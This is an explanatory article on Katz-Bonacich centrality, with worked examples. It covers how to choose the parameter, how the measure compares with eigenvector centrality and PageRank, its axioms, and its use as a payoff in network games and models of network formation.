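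But the default is a different fraction of the limit in each network. In a star with 100 outer members, λ is 10, so the limit is 0.1, and the default is 1/101, about a tenth of the limit. In a large network where almost everyone has ten links and nobody has more, the limit is also about 0.1, but the default is 1/11, about 90% of it. The default therefore gives scores close to a count of links in one network and close to eigenvector centrality in another. In Katz's group, where nobody makes more than three choices, the default is 0.25, and the top three are Fay, Dora and Ann, the popularity order that Katz devised his index to correct.

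Another approach is to ask how far influence travels. Bonacich interprets α as the probability that a contact passes a message on, so that a message travels 1/(1 − α) links on average. In Bonacich and Rodan's *Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter*, he gives α = 1/3 as the value for influence that reaches three links away. By his formula, however, α = 1/3 gives an average of 1.5 links, and an average of three requires α = 2/3. In Katz's group 2/3 is above the limit, so an investigator who thought 2/3 was the right value could not use the infinite sum.

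Given an independent measure of status or power, such as salaries, one can also estimate α by trying many values and keeping the one whose scores correlate best with the measure. Bonacich recommends this, especially for comparing networks, and Rodan, in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, supplies a program for it. But Rodan is sceptical of the result because intermediate values are hard to interpret. In 99% of the artificial networks he generated, a combination of the scores at the two ends of the range and at α = 0 reproduced at least 90% of the variation in the scores at intermediate values. He suggests using those three scores in a regression instead of searching for the best α. Also, if one chooses α to fit the salaries best, one cannot then use the same data to show that centrality explains salaries.

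### Negative values

Rodan's range includes negative values because Bonacich allowed a negative α for bargaining, where a well-connected partner is a disadvantage. The sum is still finite if |α| < 1/λ. Bonacich uses a positive α when dealing with one person does not prevent dealing with another, as in passing on news, and a negative α when it does, as in selling a car.

His evidence comes from experiments by Karen Cook and colleagues. In one of them, five people stood in a line and neighbours bargained over how to split 24 points, but each person could make only one deal per round. The person in the middle is the most central by the usual measures, but the people on either side of the middle did best. They earned 13.97 points on average in a deal with the middle person and 15.43 in a deal with the person at the end, who had nobody else to trade with. Bonacich's version of the score, which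 gives direct links a weight of 1, produces this order only when α is negative:

| α | End | Next to the end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.46 | 6.15 | 6.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 0.77 |

The negative score also ranks the middle person above the people at the ends, which matches the smaller profit others made from the middle person. Cook and colleagues had expected those two positions to be equally weak.

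This is suggestive but not a real test, because Bonacich designed the measure to account for these results. The score also failed on one of the four networks he examined. In that network, a central person has three neighbours, each with one further contact. Each person's score is proportional to their number of links whatever α is. Bonacich got the right order by making some of the links one-way, a change he calls ad hoc. The results for that network and two of the others came from simulations rather than people.

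Whether the sign matters in practice depends on the network. Rodan calculated scores at both ends of the range and found that the two sets had a correlation above 0.98 for a network of society women in the American South and for one of international trade. For families in Renaissance Florence, a sparser network with longer chains, the correlation was 0.686. If the two sets of scores are nearly identical, the same data will support both the assumption that powerful contacts are harmful and the assumption that they are helpful.

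Bonacich objects that correlation hides large differences. In the three-person line, the end members' scores change from 0.5 to −0.5 when α goes from one end of its range to the other, while the middle member's score stays at 0.71, yet the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. He also insists that the sign of α should come from theory, so a negative α in a study of popularity at school would be wrong even if the scores hardly changed. The RDocumentation manual page for an R function that computes his measure warns that the scores are unstable when α changes, particularly when it is negative, and advises against an ad hoc choice.

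### Stopping after a fixed number of links

Diffusion centrality avoids the upper limit on α by stopping the sum. For a member i and a number of periods T, it is

α × (walks of one link from i) + α² × (walks of two links from i) + … + α^T × (walks of T links from i)

This sum is finite for every α because it has only T terms. With T = 1, it is α times the number of outgoing links. As T grows, the sum approaches the broadcast form of Katz centrality if α is below 1/λ. Banerjee and colleagues show that if α is 1/λ or more, the scores grow without limit, but their proportions approach those of eigenvector centrality, provided that walks on the network do not alternate between two groups, as they do on the line.

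Raising T therefore changes the ranking in much the same way as raising α. In Katz's group with α = 1/2, the top three are Fay, Dora and Ann, in that order, if the sum of arriving walks stops after one or two links. Ann ties with Dora at three links, the order is Fay, Ann, Dora from four to eight, and Ann takes the lead at nine. The same three orders appear in the same sequence when α rises and the sum has no cutoff.

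The drawback is that diffusion centrality has a second parameter to choose, the maximum walk length T. According to *Zoo of Centralities*, the study that introduced the measure set α to exactly 1/λ, the smallest value at which the infinite sum fails to converge. At that value, each additional link multiplies the number of walks by about λ and the weight of each walk by 1/λ, so all long lengths count about equally and T alone determines how far the score reaches.

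## How does Katz centrality differ from eigenvector centrality and PageRank?

Katz centrality, eigenvector centrality and PageRank all make a member's score depend on the scores of those who choose it. Eigenvector centrality is the oldest of the three. According to Vigna, the chess player Oscar Gelbfuhs suggested in 1873 that tournament players should receive the scores of the opponents they had beaten, plus half the scores of those they had drawn with. The organizers could then repeat the calculation with the new scores. In 1895 the mathematician Edmund Landau pointed out that the ranking depended on how many times they repeated it. He instead proposed scores that another repetition would multiply by the same factor, which makes them an eigenvector. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, published PageRank, the newest of the three, in 1998 as a way to rank web pages.

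### Three recursions and two switches

In the receive form, a link from i to j is a vote by i for j, and the three scores are:

- eigenvector centrality: e_j = sum over i of A_ij e_i / λ
- Katz-Bonacich centrality: b_j = 1 + sum over i of α A_ij b_i
- PageRank: p_j = (1 − β)/n + sum over i of β A_ij p_i / d_i

Here n is the number of members, d_i is the number of links that i makes, and β is PageRank's damping factor, a number between 0 and 1 that Brin and Page set to 0.85. The Katz recursion uses b = 1 + c to make the free starting amount explicit.

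Katz centrality, eigenvector centrality and PageRank differ in two ways. First, Katz centrality gives every member a starting amount of 1 regardless of its links, and PageRank gives (1 − β)/n, while eigenvector centrality gives none. Second, a member who makes three links gives a third of its vote to each in PageRank, but gives its full vote to each in the other two measures. *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities* (Was and Skibski, 2021) describes this second difference as copying something along every link versus splitting it among the links.

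Two switches allow four combinations:

| | Full vote to each choice | Vote divided among choices |
|---|---|---|
| No free amount | eigenvector centrality | Seeley's index |
| Free amount | Katz centrality | PageRank |

The fourth score is named after John Seeley, who proposed it in 1949 to measure popularity among children. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, point out that in an undirected network it ranks members by their number of links. In the line 1–2–3, for example, each end member passes its whole score to the middle member, which passes half of its own score to each end, so the scores are in the proportions 1, 2 and 1. Eigenvector centrality gives 1, √2 and 1.

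PageRank also models a person who surfs the web at random. At each step the surfer follows a random link from the current page with probability β, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. Liao, Mariani and colleagues calculate in *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) that the surfer follows β/(1 − β) links on average between jumps, which is 5.67 for β = 0.85. They also report a study of citations that used β = 0.5, which gives an average of one link, because researchers often check a paper's references but rarely the references of those references.

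Each link in a walk multiplies the walk's weight by α in Katz centrality and by β/d_i in PageRank, where d_i is the number of links made by the member i that the link leaves. If every member makes the same number of links, d, the two rankings are identical when α = β/d, so dividing by d_i matters only when some members make more links than others. The division also keeps PageRank scores finite in any network for any β below 1, whereas α in Katz centrality must be small enough for the particular network.

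### The scores in Katz's group

These are the scores for the six people in the example that Katz invented, with α = 1/2 and β = 0.85. Each row is rescaled to add up to 1, apart from rounding:

| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dora | Ed | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.316 | 0 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.151 | 0.278 |
| Katz centrality | 0.288 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.252 | 0.137 | 0.279 |
| Seeley's index | 0.294 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.118 | 0.353 |
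| PageRank | 0.257 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.224 | 0.120 | 0.322 |

In this group, the free amount decides whether Ben and Carl get anything, and division decides who comes first.

Ben and Carl get votes only from each other. Eigenvector centrality requires λ × Ben = Carl and λ × Carl = Ben, so λ² × Ben = Ben. Since λ is about 1.684, both must score 0. Ben's share of walks shrinks towards zero as the walks get longer, because only one walk of each length ends at him while the number ending at Ann keeps growing. Katz centrality and PageRank give everyone a free amount, so Ben and Carl have something to pass to each other. Their Katz scores tie, but Carl has the higher PageRank because Ben divides his vote between two people and Carl divides his among three.

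Ann and Fay swap places because Ann chooses only Fay. In PageRank, Ann's whole vote goes to Fay and adds 0.85 × 0.257 = 0.218 to Fay's score, about two thirds of its total. Fay splits her vote between two people, so she adds only 0.137 to Ann's score. In Katz centrality neither vote is split, and the two women add nearly equal amounts to each other's scores.

### Where eigenvector centrality breaks down

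A member with a score of zero, like Ben or Carl, also passes nothing on to others. Suppose that paper 3 cites paper 2, which cites paper 1. Nobody cites paper 3, so its score is 0 and its citation adds nothing to paper 2's score. Paper 2 therefore also scores 0 and adds nothing to paper 1's score. Every paper in a network without cycles gets a score of zero in this way, so Liao and colleagues conclude that eigenvector centrality is useless for citations between scientific papers. Formally, λ is 0 in such a network, so the recursion would divide by zero. The Katz scores c of papers 1, 2 and 3 are α + α², α and 0, which puts the papers in a sensible order.

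The same problem affects networks that do have cycles. Astuti and Piras (2026), in *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data*, scored 1.6 million Italian firms using their 2019 invoices. In one version, each firm's score depends on the scores of its customers. About 600,000 firms only buy, so their eigenvector centrality is zero. A firm that sells only to them also scores zero, even if it has thousands of such customers. With Katz centrality, at 85% of the upper limit on α, every firm scores at least 1, and the scores span three orders of magnitude instead of ten. The 100 highest-ranked firms are almost the same for both measures, though.

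Disconnected networks cause a different problem. If a network consists of a triangle and a separate line of three, the triangle has the larger growth factor, 2 against 1.41, so its members have all the eigenvector centrality and everyone in the line has zero. With α = 0.4, the Katz scores are 4 for each member of the triangle, 1.65 for the middle of the line and 1.06 for its ends. *Comparing Probabilistic Influence-Spreading Centralities to Commonly-Used Centrality Measures* leaves out eigenvector centrality for this reason, and Stachurski and Sargent (2022), in *Economic Networks*, introduce Katz centrality as a remedy for networks in which some members cannot reach others. *A local eigenvector centrality* (2025) adds that Katz centrality gives every member a positive score, which is true of b but not of c, since a member whom nobody chooses has c = 0. Such a member still passes α to each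 member it chooses, as the citation example requires.

Even in a connected network, eigenvector centrality can be concentrated in one part. Sharkey (2018), in *Localization of eigenvector centrality in networks with a cut vertex*, joined two copies of a 34-member karate club network through one extra person, who knew member 2 in the first copy and member 13 in the second. Almost all members of the first copy scored about 3.16 times as high as their counterparts in the second. The friendships within the two copies are identical, so the difference comes only from which member of each copy the extra person knew.

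Sharkey also joined two random networks of fifty people with slightly different densities, 6.32 and 5.84 links per person. Average eigenvector centrality was 7.3 times as high in the denser half as in the sparser half, although the connecting person had more contacts in the sparser half. The growth factors of the two halves are 7.171 and 6.856, which differ by less than 5%. But eigenvector centrality depends on extremely long walks, and after 100 links this difference compounds to a factor of about 90.

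Sharkey considers Katz centrality more robust. At half the upper limit on α, each extra link in a walk roughly halves its contribution, so walks of more than ten links make up about a thousandth of the total and small differences compound little. Katz centrality becomes less robust as α approaches the limit.

### Katz centrality as an eigenvector

Katz centrality is also the eigenvector centrality of a slightly different network. Vigna derives this from a theorem that Alfred Brauer published in 1952, in a series of papers that Katz himself cited. Let r be the eigenvector centrality of A in the broadcast form, scaled so that its entries add up to λ. Multiply every existing link by αλ, which is below 1, and let each member i also send a link of weight (1 − αλ) r_i to everybody, including itself. The new matrix is:

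M_ij = αλ A_ij + (1 − αλ) r_i

The largest eigenvalue of M is still λ, and its eigenvector in the receive form is b.

One can check this by adding up what member j receives when each member i has score b_i. The original links contribute αλ times the sum of A_ij b_i over i, which equals λ(b_j − 1) by the Katz recursion. The added links contribute (1 − αλ)S to every member, where S is the sum of r_i b_i. Multiplying each member's Katz recursion by that member's r and adding up the results gives S = λ + αλS, so S = λ/(1 − αλ) and the added links contribute λ. The total is λ(b_j − 1) + λ = λb_j, as an eigenvector requires.

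In Katz's group with α = 1/2, αλ is about 0.84, so each original choice keeps 84% of its weight. Everybody also casts a weak extra vote for everybody, with a weight ranging from 0.019 for each of Ann's to 0.078 for each of Carl's. Ben and Carl receive these votes from the rest of the group, so their scores are no longer zero.

The same construction turns Seeley's index into PageRank. The links become shares of a vote, λ becomes 1, every r_i becomes 1/n, and the weak votes become the surfer's random jumps. PageRank's β therefore corresponds to αλ, which is α as a fraction of its upper limit, 1/λ. For Katz centrality, Astuti and Piras set α to 85% of this limit, which corresponds to Google's β = 0.85.

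### When should a vote be divided?

The main criticism of Katz centrality is that a member with a high score can pass its full weight to any number of others. Liao and colleagues warn that an important member can raise the scores of a whole group by linking to all of it. Astuti and Piras give the example of Google, which links to so many pages that a link from it should be only weak evidence of a page's importance.

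Suppose that Fay names Ben as well as Ann and Dora. This extra choice raises λ from 1.68 to 2.11, which lowers the limit on α from 0.59 to 0.47. With α = 1/2, everybody's Katz centrality would then be infinite, so the table uses α = 1/4.

| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dora | Ed | Fay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz, before | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1.63 | 5.54 |
| Katz, after | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.53 | 1.52 | 0.63 | 1.90 | 7.04 |
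| PageRank, before | 0.257 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.224 | 0.120 | 0.322 | 1 |
| PageRank, after | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.083 | 0.180 | 0.101 | 0.310 | 1 |

Ben's Katz centrality more than triples, and no one else's falls. Fay's even rises, because Ben chooses her. In PageRank, Ben's gain is taken from Fay's votes for Ann and Dora, so their scores fall. Ann's lower score then makes her vote for Fay worth less.

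Whether to copy a node's score along each of its links, as Katz and eigenvector centrality do, or divide it among them, as PageRank does, depends on what the links carry. A person who tells a piece of news to three friends instead of two does not tell any of them less, so copying is the natural assumption. Money, time and attention are limited, so a person who spends them on three friends instead of two has less for each. Endorsements are somewhere in between. If a teacher recommends every student in the class, each recommendation is worth little, but a scientist's citation of a paper doesn't become worthless because the reference list is long.

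Dividing each firm's vote among its suppliers, as PageRank does, does not necessarily spread importance more evenly. Among the Italian firms, the top 100 suppliers hold 2.5% of all Katz centrality, 5.2% of eigenvector centrality and 12.3% of PageRank. A likely reason is that many small firms buy from only a few suppliers, often the same large ones, so each of those suppliers gets a large share of each small firm's vote.

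### What the axioms say

Another way to compare scores is to write down properties that a good score should have, called axioms, and check which scores have them. Boldi and Vigna use three:

- Size: take a group in which everyone chooses everyone else and a separate one-way ring in which each member chooses the next. If either grows large enough while the other stays the same, its members should score higher.
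- Density: take a group and a ring of equal size, and connect one member of each by links in both directions. The connecting member of the group should score higher than the connecting member of the ring.
- Score monotonicity: a member that receives a new link should get a higher score.

| | Size | Density | Score monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | group only | yes | no |
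| Seeley's index | no | yes | no |
| Katz centrality | group only | yes | yes |
| PageRank | no | yes | yes |

In a group of k people who all choose each other, each person's Katz centrality is 1/(1 − α(k − 1)), which grows with k. In a ring it is 1/(1 − α), whatever the ring's length. Everyone in both networks has the same PageRank, because each member of the group receives k − 1 votes with weight 1/(k − 1), and each member of the ring receives one vote with weight 1. Belonging to a large, close-knit group therefore does not in itself raise a person's PageRank.

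Eigenvector centrality fails monotonicity, the requirement that a new link raise the score of the member that receives it, because it can leave that member's score at zero. If a network consists of a close-knit group and two isolated people, and one of the two links to the other, both still score zero. A new link always raises the recipient's Katz centrality, provided that α is still below its limit afterwards, because the link adds walks and removes none. A new link also raises the recipient's PageRank if the member that makes the link had a positive score. However, Boldi and Vigna show that this can fail if some members make no links and the scores are rescaled to add up to 1.

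A higher score does not guarantee a higher rank, since a new link can raise others' scores even more. *Monotonicity in Undirected Networks* (2022) proves that a new undirected link always raises a member's Katz score but can lower its rank when α is close to the limit. If α is small enough, the rank cannot fall. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) reports a 2017 proof that PageRank satisfies rank monotonicity. In a game, a player who wants to rank first may refuse a link that a player who wants a high score would accept.

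Was and Skibski give each of the four scores in the two-by-two table a set of five axioms that no other score satisfies. Three axioms hold for all four scores, and four more correspond to the switches, division and the free amount. The axioms for division concern what happens when the weight of all of one member's outgoing links is doubled. Under PageRank and Seeley's index nothing changes, because only the proportions of a vote matter. Under Katz and eigenvector centrality the doubled links count twice as much, and other members' scores stay the same only if the member's incoming links and free amount are also halved. For the free amount, Katz centrality and PageRank give a member with no links exactly that amount, while eigenvector centrality and Seeley's index satisfy a condition on rings instead. The axioms show what a modeller assumes by choosing a score, but not which assumption is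 true of a given network.

Boldi and Vigna also tested the scores on 149 searches in a collection of 25 million government web pages. They ranked the pages that matched each search by score alone and counted how many of the top ten were relevant. The share was about 12% for Katz centrality, 11% for PageRank, 10% for eigenvector centrality and 6% with no ranking. When they ignored links between pages of the same site, PageRank was slightly ahead of Katz centrality, with both close to 13%. They warn that differences this small are within the margin of error. A standard ranking based on the text of the pages reached 56%, so none of the scores is a good measure of relevance on its own.

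### Fixed and growing totals

PageRank scores add up to 1 if every member makes at least one link. The free amounts add up to 1 − β, and each member passes on β times its score, so the total P satisfies P = (1 − β) + βP, which gives P = 1. If a member makes no links, the total falls below 1 because that member's share isn't passed on. The usual fix is to divide that share equally among all members.

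Katz scores have no fixed total, which is why Fay's extra choice could raise the sum from 5.54 to 7.04. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would change a player's incentives. When Fay names Ben, her Katz centrality rises from 1.63 to 1.90, but her share of the total falls from 29% to 27%, so she benefits if her payoff is her score and loses if it is her share. PageRank scores always add up to 1, so if they are the payoff, any gain for one player is a loss for the others taken together. A single new link can raise the Katz centrality of everyone in the network.

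## Why would an agent's payoff be its Katz centrality?

Modellers justify using Katz centrality as a player's payoff in two ways. Some argue that players want influence and that a discounted count of walks measures it. Others define a game without reference to centrality, in which players choose how hard to work, and show that each player's effort and payoff depend on their Katz score.

### Influence as the goal

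Balaji R and colleagues argue for this payoff directly. In their model, the weight of the link from i to j is the money, time or attention that agent i spends on j, and it measures i's direct influence on j. Since j influences others in turn, i also influences them indirectly. Adding up an agent's direct and indirect influence over chains of all lengths gives the broadcast form of Katz centrality.

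This argument assumes that influence multiplies along a chain, that influences arriving by different routes add up, and that an agent values influence over everybody equally, including influence that returns to itself. The second assumption is the most doubtful. An advertiser whose message reaches one customer by three routes has won at most one customer. The direct argument is open to this objection because it defines influence as the sum, but the effort game is not, because there the sum follows from how players respond to one another.

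### Effort among neighbours

Suppose that each player chooses a level of effort, x_i, which cannot be negative, and receives the payoff

x_i − x_i²/2 + α x_i × (sum over j of A_ij x_j)

The first term is what effort earns by itself, and the second is its cost, which rises faster as effort increases. The third term makes effort more rewarding when a player's neighbours also work hard, as when pupils study together. *Distributions of Centrality on Networks* (Dasaratha, 2019) uses this payoff.

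A small increase in effort changes the payoff at a rate of 1 − x_i + α × (the neighbours' total effort). The player gains by working harder as long as this rate is positive, so the best response is the effort at which it reaches zero:

x_i = 1 + sum over j of α A_ij x_j

This is the recursion for the broadcast form of Katz-Bonacich centrality, b, so if every player plays a best response, player i's effort is b_i, which equals 1 + c_i.

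The equilibrium payoff follows in one step. The first and third terms together are x_i times the right-hand side of the best response, which is x_i² at equilibrium. Subtracting the cost leaves x_i²/2, so the payoff is (1 + c_i)²/2. With α = 0.25, a line and a triangle of three players give:

| | Katz centrality | Effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the line | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| Middle of the line | 0.71 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
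| Triangle, each player | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The payoff rises whenever the score rises, so a player ranks networks in the same order by payoff as by Katz centrality. But the gains differ in size, which affects the choice of links once links have a cost. For example, a link between the two ends of the line raises each end's score by 0.57 and its payoff by 0.98. Dasaratha points out that the unsquared score is the right measure if the modeller cares about an outcome that effort determines, such as a pupil's grades.

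The walks also arise when players repeatedly adjust their efforts. In *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025), every player repeatedly chooses a best response to the previous round's efforts. If the players on the line start with no effort, they all choose 1 in the first round. In the second round the middle player chooses 1.5 and the ends choose 1.25, and in the third they choose 1.625 and 1.375. Each round adds the walks that are one link longer. The middle player's effort rises by 0.5 in the second round because of its two walks of one link, and by 0.125 in the third because of its two walks of two links.

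Both of those two-link walks are round trips. Round trips distort a count of news, but in the effort game they represent feedback. When the middle player works harder, so do the players at the ends, which makes the middle player's own effort more rewarding. This feedback is the best reason to count all walks and not just paths.

However, the game has an equilibrium only if the feedback between players weakens with each round. In the triangle with α = 0.5, each player's best response is one more than the average effort of the other two. As the players respond to one another, their efforts go 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the game has no equilibrium.

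### Gaining from others and influencing them

In a directed network, the effort game rewards agents for gaining from others' effort rather than for influencing others, because A_ij is the extent to which i gains from j's effort. Suppose Ann learns from Ben but Ben learns nothing from Ann. The only link runs from Ann to Ben, so Ann's effort is 1 + α and Ben's is 1. Ann has the higher score and the higher payoff, even though Ben is the one who influences somebody.

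Golub measures influence separately, by what he calls keyness, the rate at which total effort rises as one player's own reward for effort rises. Keyness counts the walks that arrive at a player, so Ben's is 1 + α and Ann's is 1. The two measures are equal when all links run both ways with the same strength.

Balaji R and colleagues cite the effort game to support their payoff, but their links are directed. The effort game supports the payoff if the weight that i puts on j is, for example, time that i spends learning from j. The support is weaker for advertising, where i's spending gives i influence over j and the effort game would reward j.

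### The general theorem

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, prove the result for a wider class of games, in which players may also compete with everyone in the network. In simplified notation, their payoff is

v x_i − (h + g) x_i²/2 − g x_i × (everyone else's total effort) + f x_i × (sum over j of A_ij x_j)

Here v is the value of effort by itself, g is the strength of the general rivalry, f is the strength of the help between neighbours, and h determines how fast the returns to a player's own effort fall. Joshi and Mahmud (2014), in *Network Formation under Multiple Sources of Externalities*, give the example of firms that are all rivals because they sell the same product, but where an alliance between two firms reduces the costs of both.

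Let X be the total effort of all players. The best response then satisfies

h x_i = (v − gX) + f × (sum over j of A_ij x_j)

The amount in brackets is the same for everybody, so it plays the role of the 1 in the simpler game. Each player's effort is therefore proportional to b_i, with α = f/h. Adding up the efforts gives an equation for X, and solving it leaves

x_i = v b_i / (h + gB)

where B is the sum of everybody's b. Ballester and colleagues prove that if h is greater than f times the largest eigenvalue of A, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and it is this one. The condition is the familiar one that α must be below 1/λ. In the game, it means that the returns to a player's own effort fall fast enough to outweigh the feedback between neighbours. The strength of the rivalry, g, doesn't appear in it.

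Rivalry changes what players want from the network. Take v = h = 1, f = 0.25 and g = 0.5. When the two ends of the line link to each other, the middle player's Katz centrality rises from 0.71 to 1, but its effort falls from 0.52 to 0.5 and its payoff from 0.204 to 0.188. Its b rises, but B rises by a larger proportion. With strong rivalry, a player's payoff depends on its share of the total as well as on its score.

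The theorem also covers weighted and directed links. If v differs between players, each walk counts in proportion to the v of the player at its end. But the result holds only if best responses are linear in the other players' efforts. For other payoffs, Ballester and colleagues show only that centrality gives a first approximation to the equilibrium. Similarly, *Price Setting on a Network* (2019) derives a measure of firms' influence that is proportional to Bonacich centrality when demand is linear but differs from it otherwise.

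### The key player

A player who maximizes its own score ignores what its presence does for the scores of others. Ballester and colleagues measure both with intercentrality. Their question is which player a planner should remove to reduce total effort the most, for example which member of a gang the police should arrest. Removing a player eliminates its own effort and also makes the others work less. In the game without rivalry, the total loss is the weight of all walks that pass through the player, and in an undirected network this is

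b_i² / m_ii

where m_ii is the weight of all walks from i back to i, including the walk of length zero.

The formula follows from splitting every walk that passes through i at its first arrival there. The parts after the arrival are the walks that start at i, which have a total weight of b_i. The walks that end at i also have a total weight of b_i, but each consists of a first arrival followed by a walk from i back to i. These return walks have a total weight of m_ii, so the first arrivals weigh b_i/m_ii, and multiplying the two parts gives b_i²/m_ii. In the line with α = 0.25, the middle player has b = 1.71 and m = 1.14, so its intercentrality is 2.57. Its own effort accounts for 1.71 of this, and the rest comes from the two end players, who would each work 0.43 less without it.

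The key player is not always the one who works hardest. Ballester and colleagues consider two groups of five players, where everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and an eleventh player who knows two members of each group.

| | b, α = 0.1 | Intercentrality, α = 0.1 | b, α = 0.2 | Intercentrality, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge between the groups | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Contact of the bridge | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
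| Other group member | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

The bridge's contacts have the most links and the highest centrality at both values of α. At α = 0.1 they are also the key players. At α = 0.2 the key player is the bridge, because long walks matter more and removing it cuts every walk between the groups. Total effort then falls from 91.67 to 50.

A planner who can remove two players should choose them as a pair, rather than remove the key player and then the next one. At α = 0.2, removing the bridge and one contact leaves a total effort of 35, while removing one contact from each group leaves 24.4.

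Because players ignore their effect on others, they also work less than is best for the group. *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks* (2026), which applies the game to scientists' output, shows that the same formula with the peer effects doubled gives the efforts that maximize the sum of payoffs. In a triangle with α = 0.1, each player chooses an effort of 1.25 and earns 0.78, but each would earn 0.83 if all three chose 1.67. Golub proves that, in an undirected network, the maximum total payoff is at most (1 − αλ)²/(1 − 2αλ) times the equilibrium total. This ratio is 1.07 in the triangle and grows without limit as αλ approaches 1/2.

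### Firms that sell in several markets

Balaji R and colleagues also cite a result about Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise. *Cournot Competition on a Network of Markets and Firms* (İlkiliç, 2009) studies firms that can sell only in the markets they are linked to, such as gas producers with pipelines to some countries. The members of the relevant network are firm-market pairs, and two pairs are neighbours if they share a firm or a market. More sales on one pair make its neighbours less profitable by raising the shared firm's costs or lowering the shared market's price.

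Suppose that firm 1 sells in markets 1 and 2, and firm 2 sells only in market 2. The price in each market is 1 minus total sales there, and a firm's cost is half the square of its total output. The best quantity for each firm-market pair is a third of 1 minus the sales on neighbouring pairs, which share its firm or its market. The three pairs form a line, with firm 1's sales in market 2 in the middle. Equilibrium sales are 2/7 at each end and 1/7 in the middle. These are a third of the Katz-Bonacich scores of a line with α = −1/3, which are 6/7, 3/7 and 6/7.

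İlkiliç shows that, in general, if we leave out pairs with no sales, equilibrium sales add the walks of even length and subtract those of odd length. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Ilkiliç use the same connection in *Cournot Competition in Networked Markets* to study entry and mergers. Fazli and Amanihamedani (2019) restate that paper's theorem in *Governance of Social Welfare in Networked Markets* and use it to choose which markets a government with a limited budget should supply.

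This result gives weaker support to a payoff that always rises with more walks, because its α is negative. Bimpikis and colleagues find that a firm can lose by entering a new market, since its rivals may compete harder in the markets it already served. Joshi and Mahmud mention a similar case with public goods, where central players can contribute less because they benefit from what less central players provide. The effort game supports Katz centrality as a payoff only when one player's effort makes its neighbours want to do more.

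### Walks or shortest paths?

Players may also want to be close to others without caring how many routes connect them. In Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model, a player receives δ^t from each other player, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 and t is the number of links on the shortest path between them. The player then pays for its own links. With δ = α = 0.25 and free links, the two payoffs for the line and the triangle are:

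| | Shortest paths | Katz centrality |
|---|---|---|
| End of the line | 0.3125 | 0.43 |
| Middle of the line | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Triangle, each player | 0.5 | 1 |

When the two ends link to each other, the middle player's shortest-path payoff stays at 0.5, because it was already linked to both. Its Katz centrality rises from 0.71 to 1, because the new link creates more walks from the middle player. Under Katz centrality, a player gains when its neighbors link to each other. The ends gain 0.19 under the shortest-path payoff and 0.57 under Katz centrality.

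The difference affects which networks are best for the group. In the connections model, replacing a two-link route with a direct link is worth only δ − δ² to each of the two players. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that if a link costs each side more than this, but not so much that no links are worthwhile, the network with the highest total payoff is a star. A star puts everybody within two links of everybody else and uses as few links as possible. Under Katz centrality, players also gain from clusters, in which many routes connect the same people.

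The shortest-path payoff suits information that somebody needs to hear only once, although it doesn't account for a second route making the information more likely to arrive. Katz centrality suits effort or encouragement that people return. The connections model also has the technical advantage that a player's payoff is finite in every network, because it can never exceed δ times the number of other players.

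### Keeping the payoff finite

Players can compare their options only if the payoff is defined for every network they could form. For a fixed network, Katz centrality requires only an α below that network's 1/λ. In a formation game, λ changes with the players' choices, so an α that is small enough for one network may be too large for another.

Suppose four players form a ring and α is 0.4. The ring's largest eigenvalue is 2, so the scores are finite because 0.4 × 2 is less than 1, and every player has b = 5. A link between two opposite players raises the eigenvalue to about 2.56, and the scores become infinite because 0.4 × 2.56 is more than 1. A modeller who solved the equations without checking this condition would find that the two linked players' scores fall from 5 to −45. The modeller would then predict that they refuse the link, although it makes their weighted count of walks infinite.

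Adding a link never lowers the largest eigenvalue, so the worst case is the network where everyone is linked to everyone. With n players and unweighted links, its largest eigenvalue is n − 1. The payoff is therefore finite on every possible network only if

α < 1/(n − 1)

Joshi and Mahmud assume that their conditions hold for every network the players could form. *Network Beliefs and Behavior with Peer Effects* (2023) needs a similar limit for players who are unsure which network they are in.

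The limit makes indirect links almost irrelevant in large sparse networks. With 1,001 players, α must be below 0.001. If each player has ten links, the largest eigenvalue is 10, so that network alone would allow any α below 0.1, a bound 100 times higher. Under the stricter limit, direct links account for more than 99% of everyone's score, so players who maximize it are mostly trying to have many links. The limit is looser for small groups. With four players, α must be below 1/3, and in a ring with α just under that, indirect links can account for almost two thirds of the score.

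One remedy is to limit how many links an agent can have. If nobody can have more than ten, the largest eigenvalue can't exceed 10, so any α below 0.1 keeps the scores finite, however many agents there are. Balaji R and colleagues instead give each agent a budget below 1 for the total weight of its outgoing links, which lets them set α to 1. If everybody has a budget of 0.8 and uses all of it, everyone's score is 4, and only 0.8 of that comes from direct links.

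A third remedy makes effort more costly for players with more links. In *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021), the cost of effort is (1 + d_i) x_i²/2, where d_i is the player's number of links. The best response divides the benefit from neighbours by 1 + d_i, so the equilibrium is finite in every network for any α from 0 to 1. But effort is no longer Katz centrality. If α = 1 and each player's effort has a standalone value of 1, every player chooses an effort of 1 in every network, and the payoff is (1 + d_i)/2, which depends only on the number of links.

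## Which networks form when links cost something and need consent?

When both players must agree to a link and both bear its cost, the networks that form depend on whether players want a high Katz score or a large share of the total. If payoffs rise with the score, each link makes further links more valuable, so the empty and complete networks are often both stable. If payoffs depend on the share, players use links to take shares from each other, and link costs can cancel most of the benefit.

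### Competing for a share

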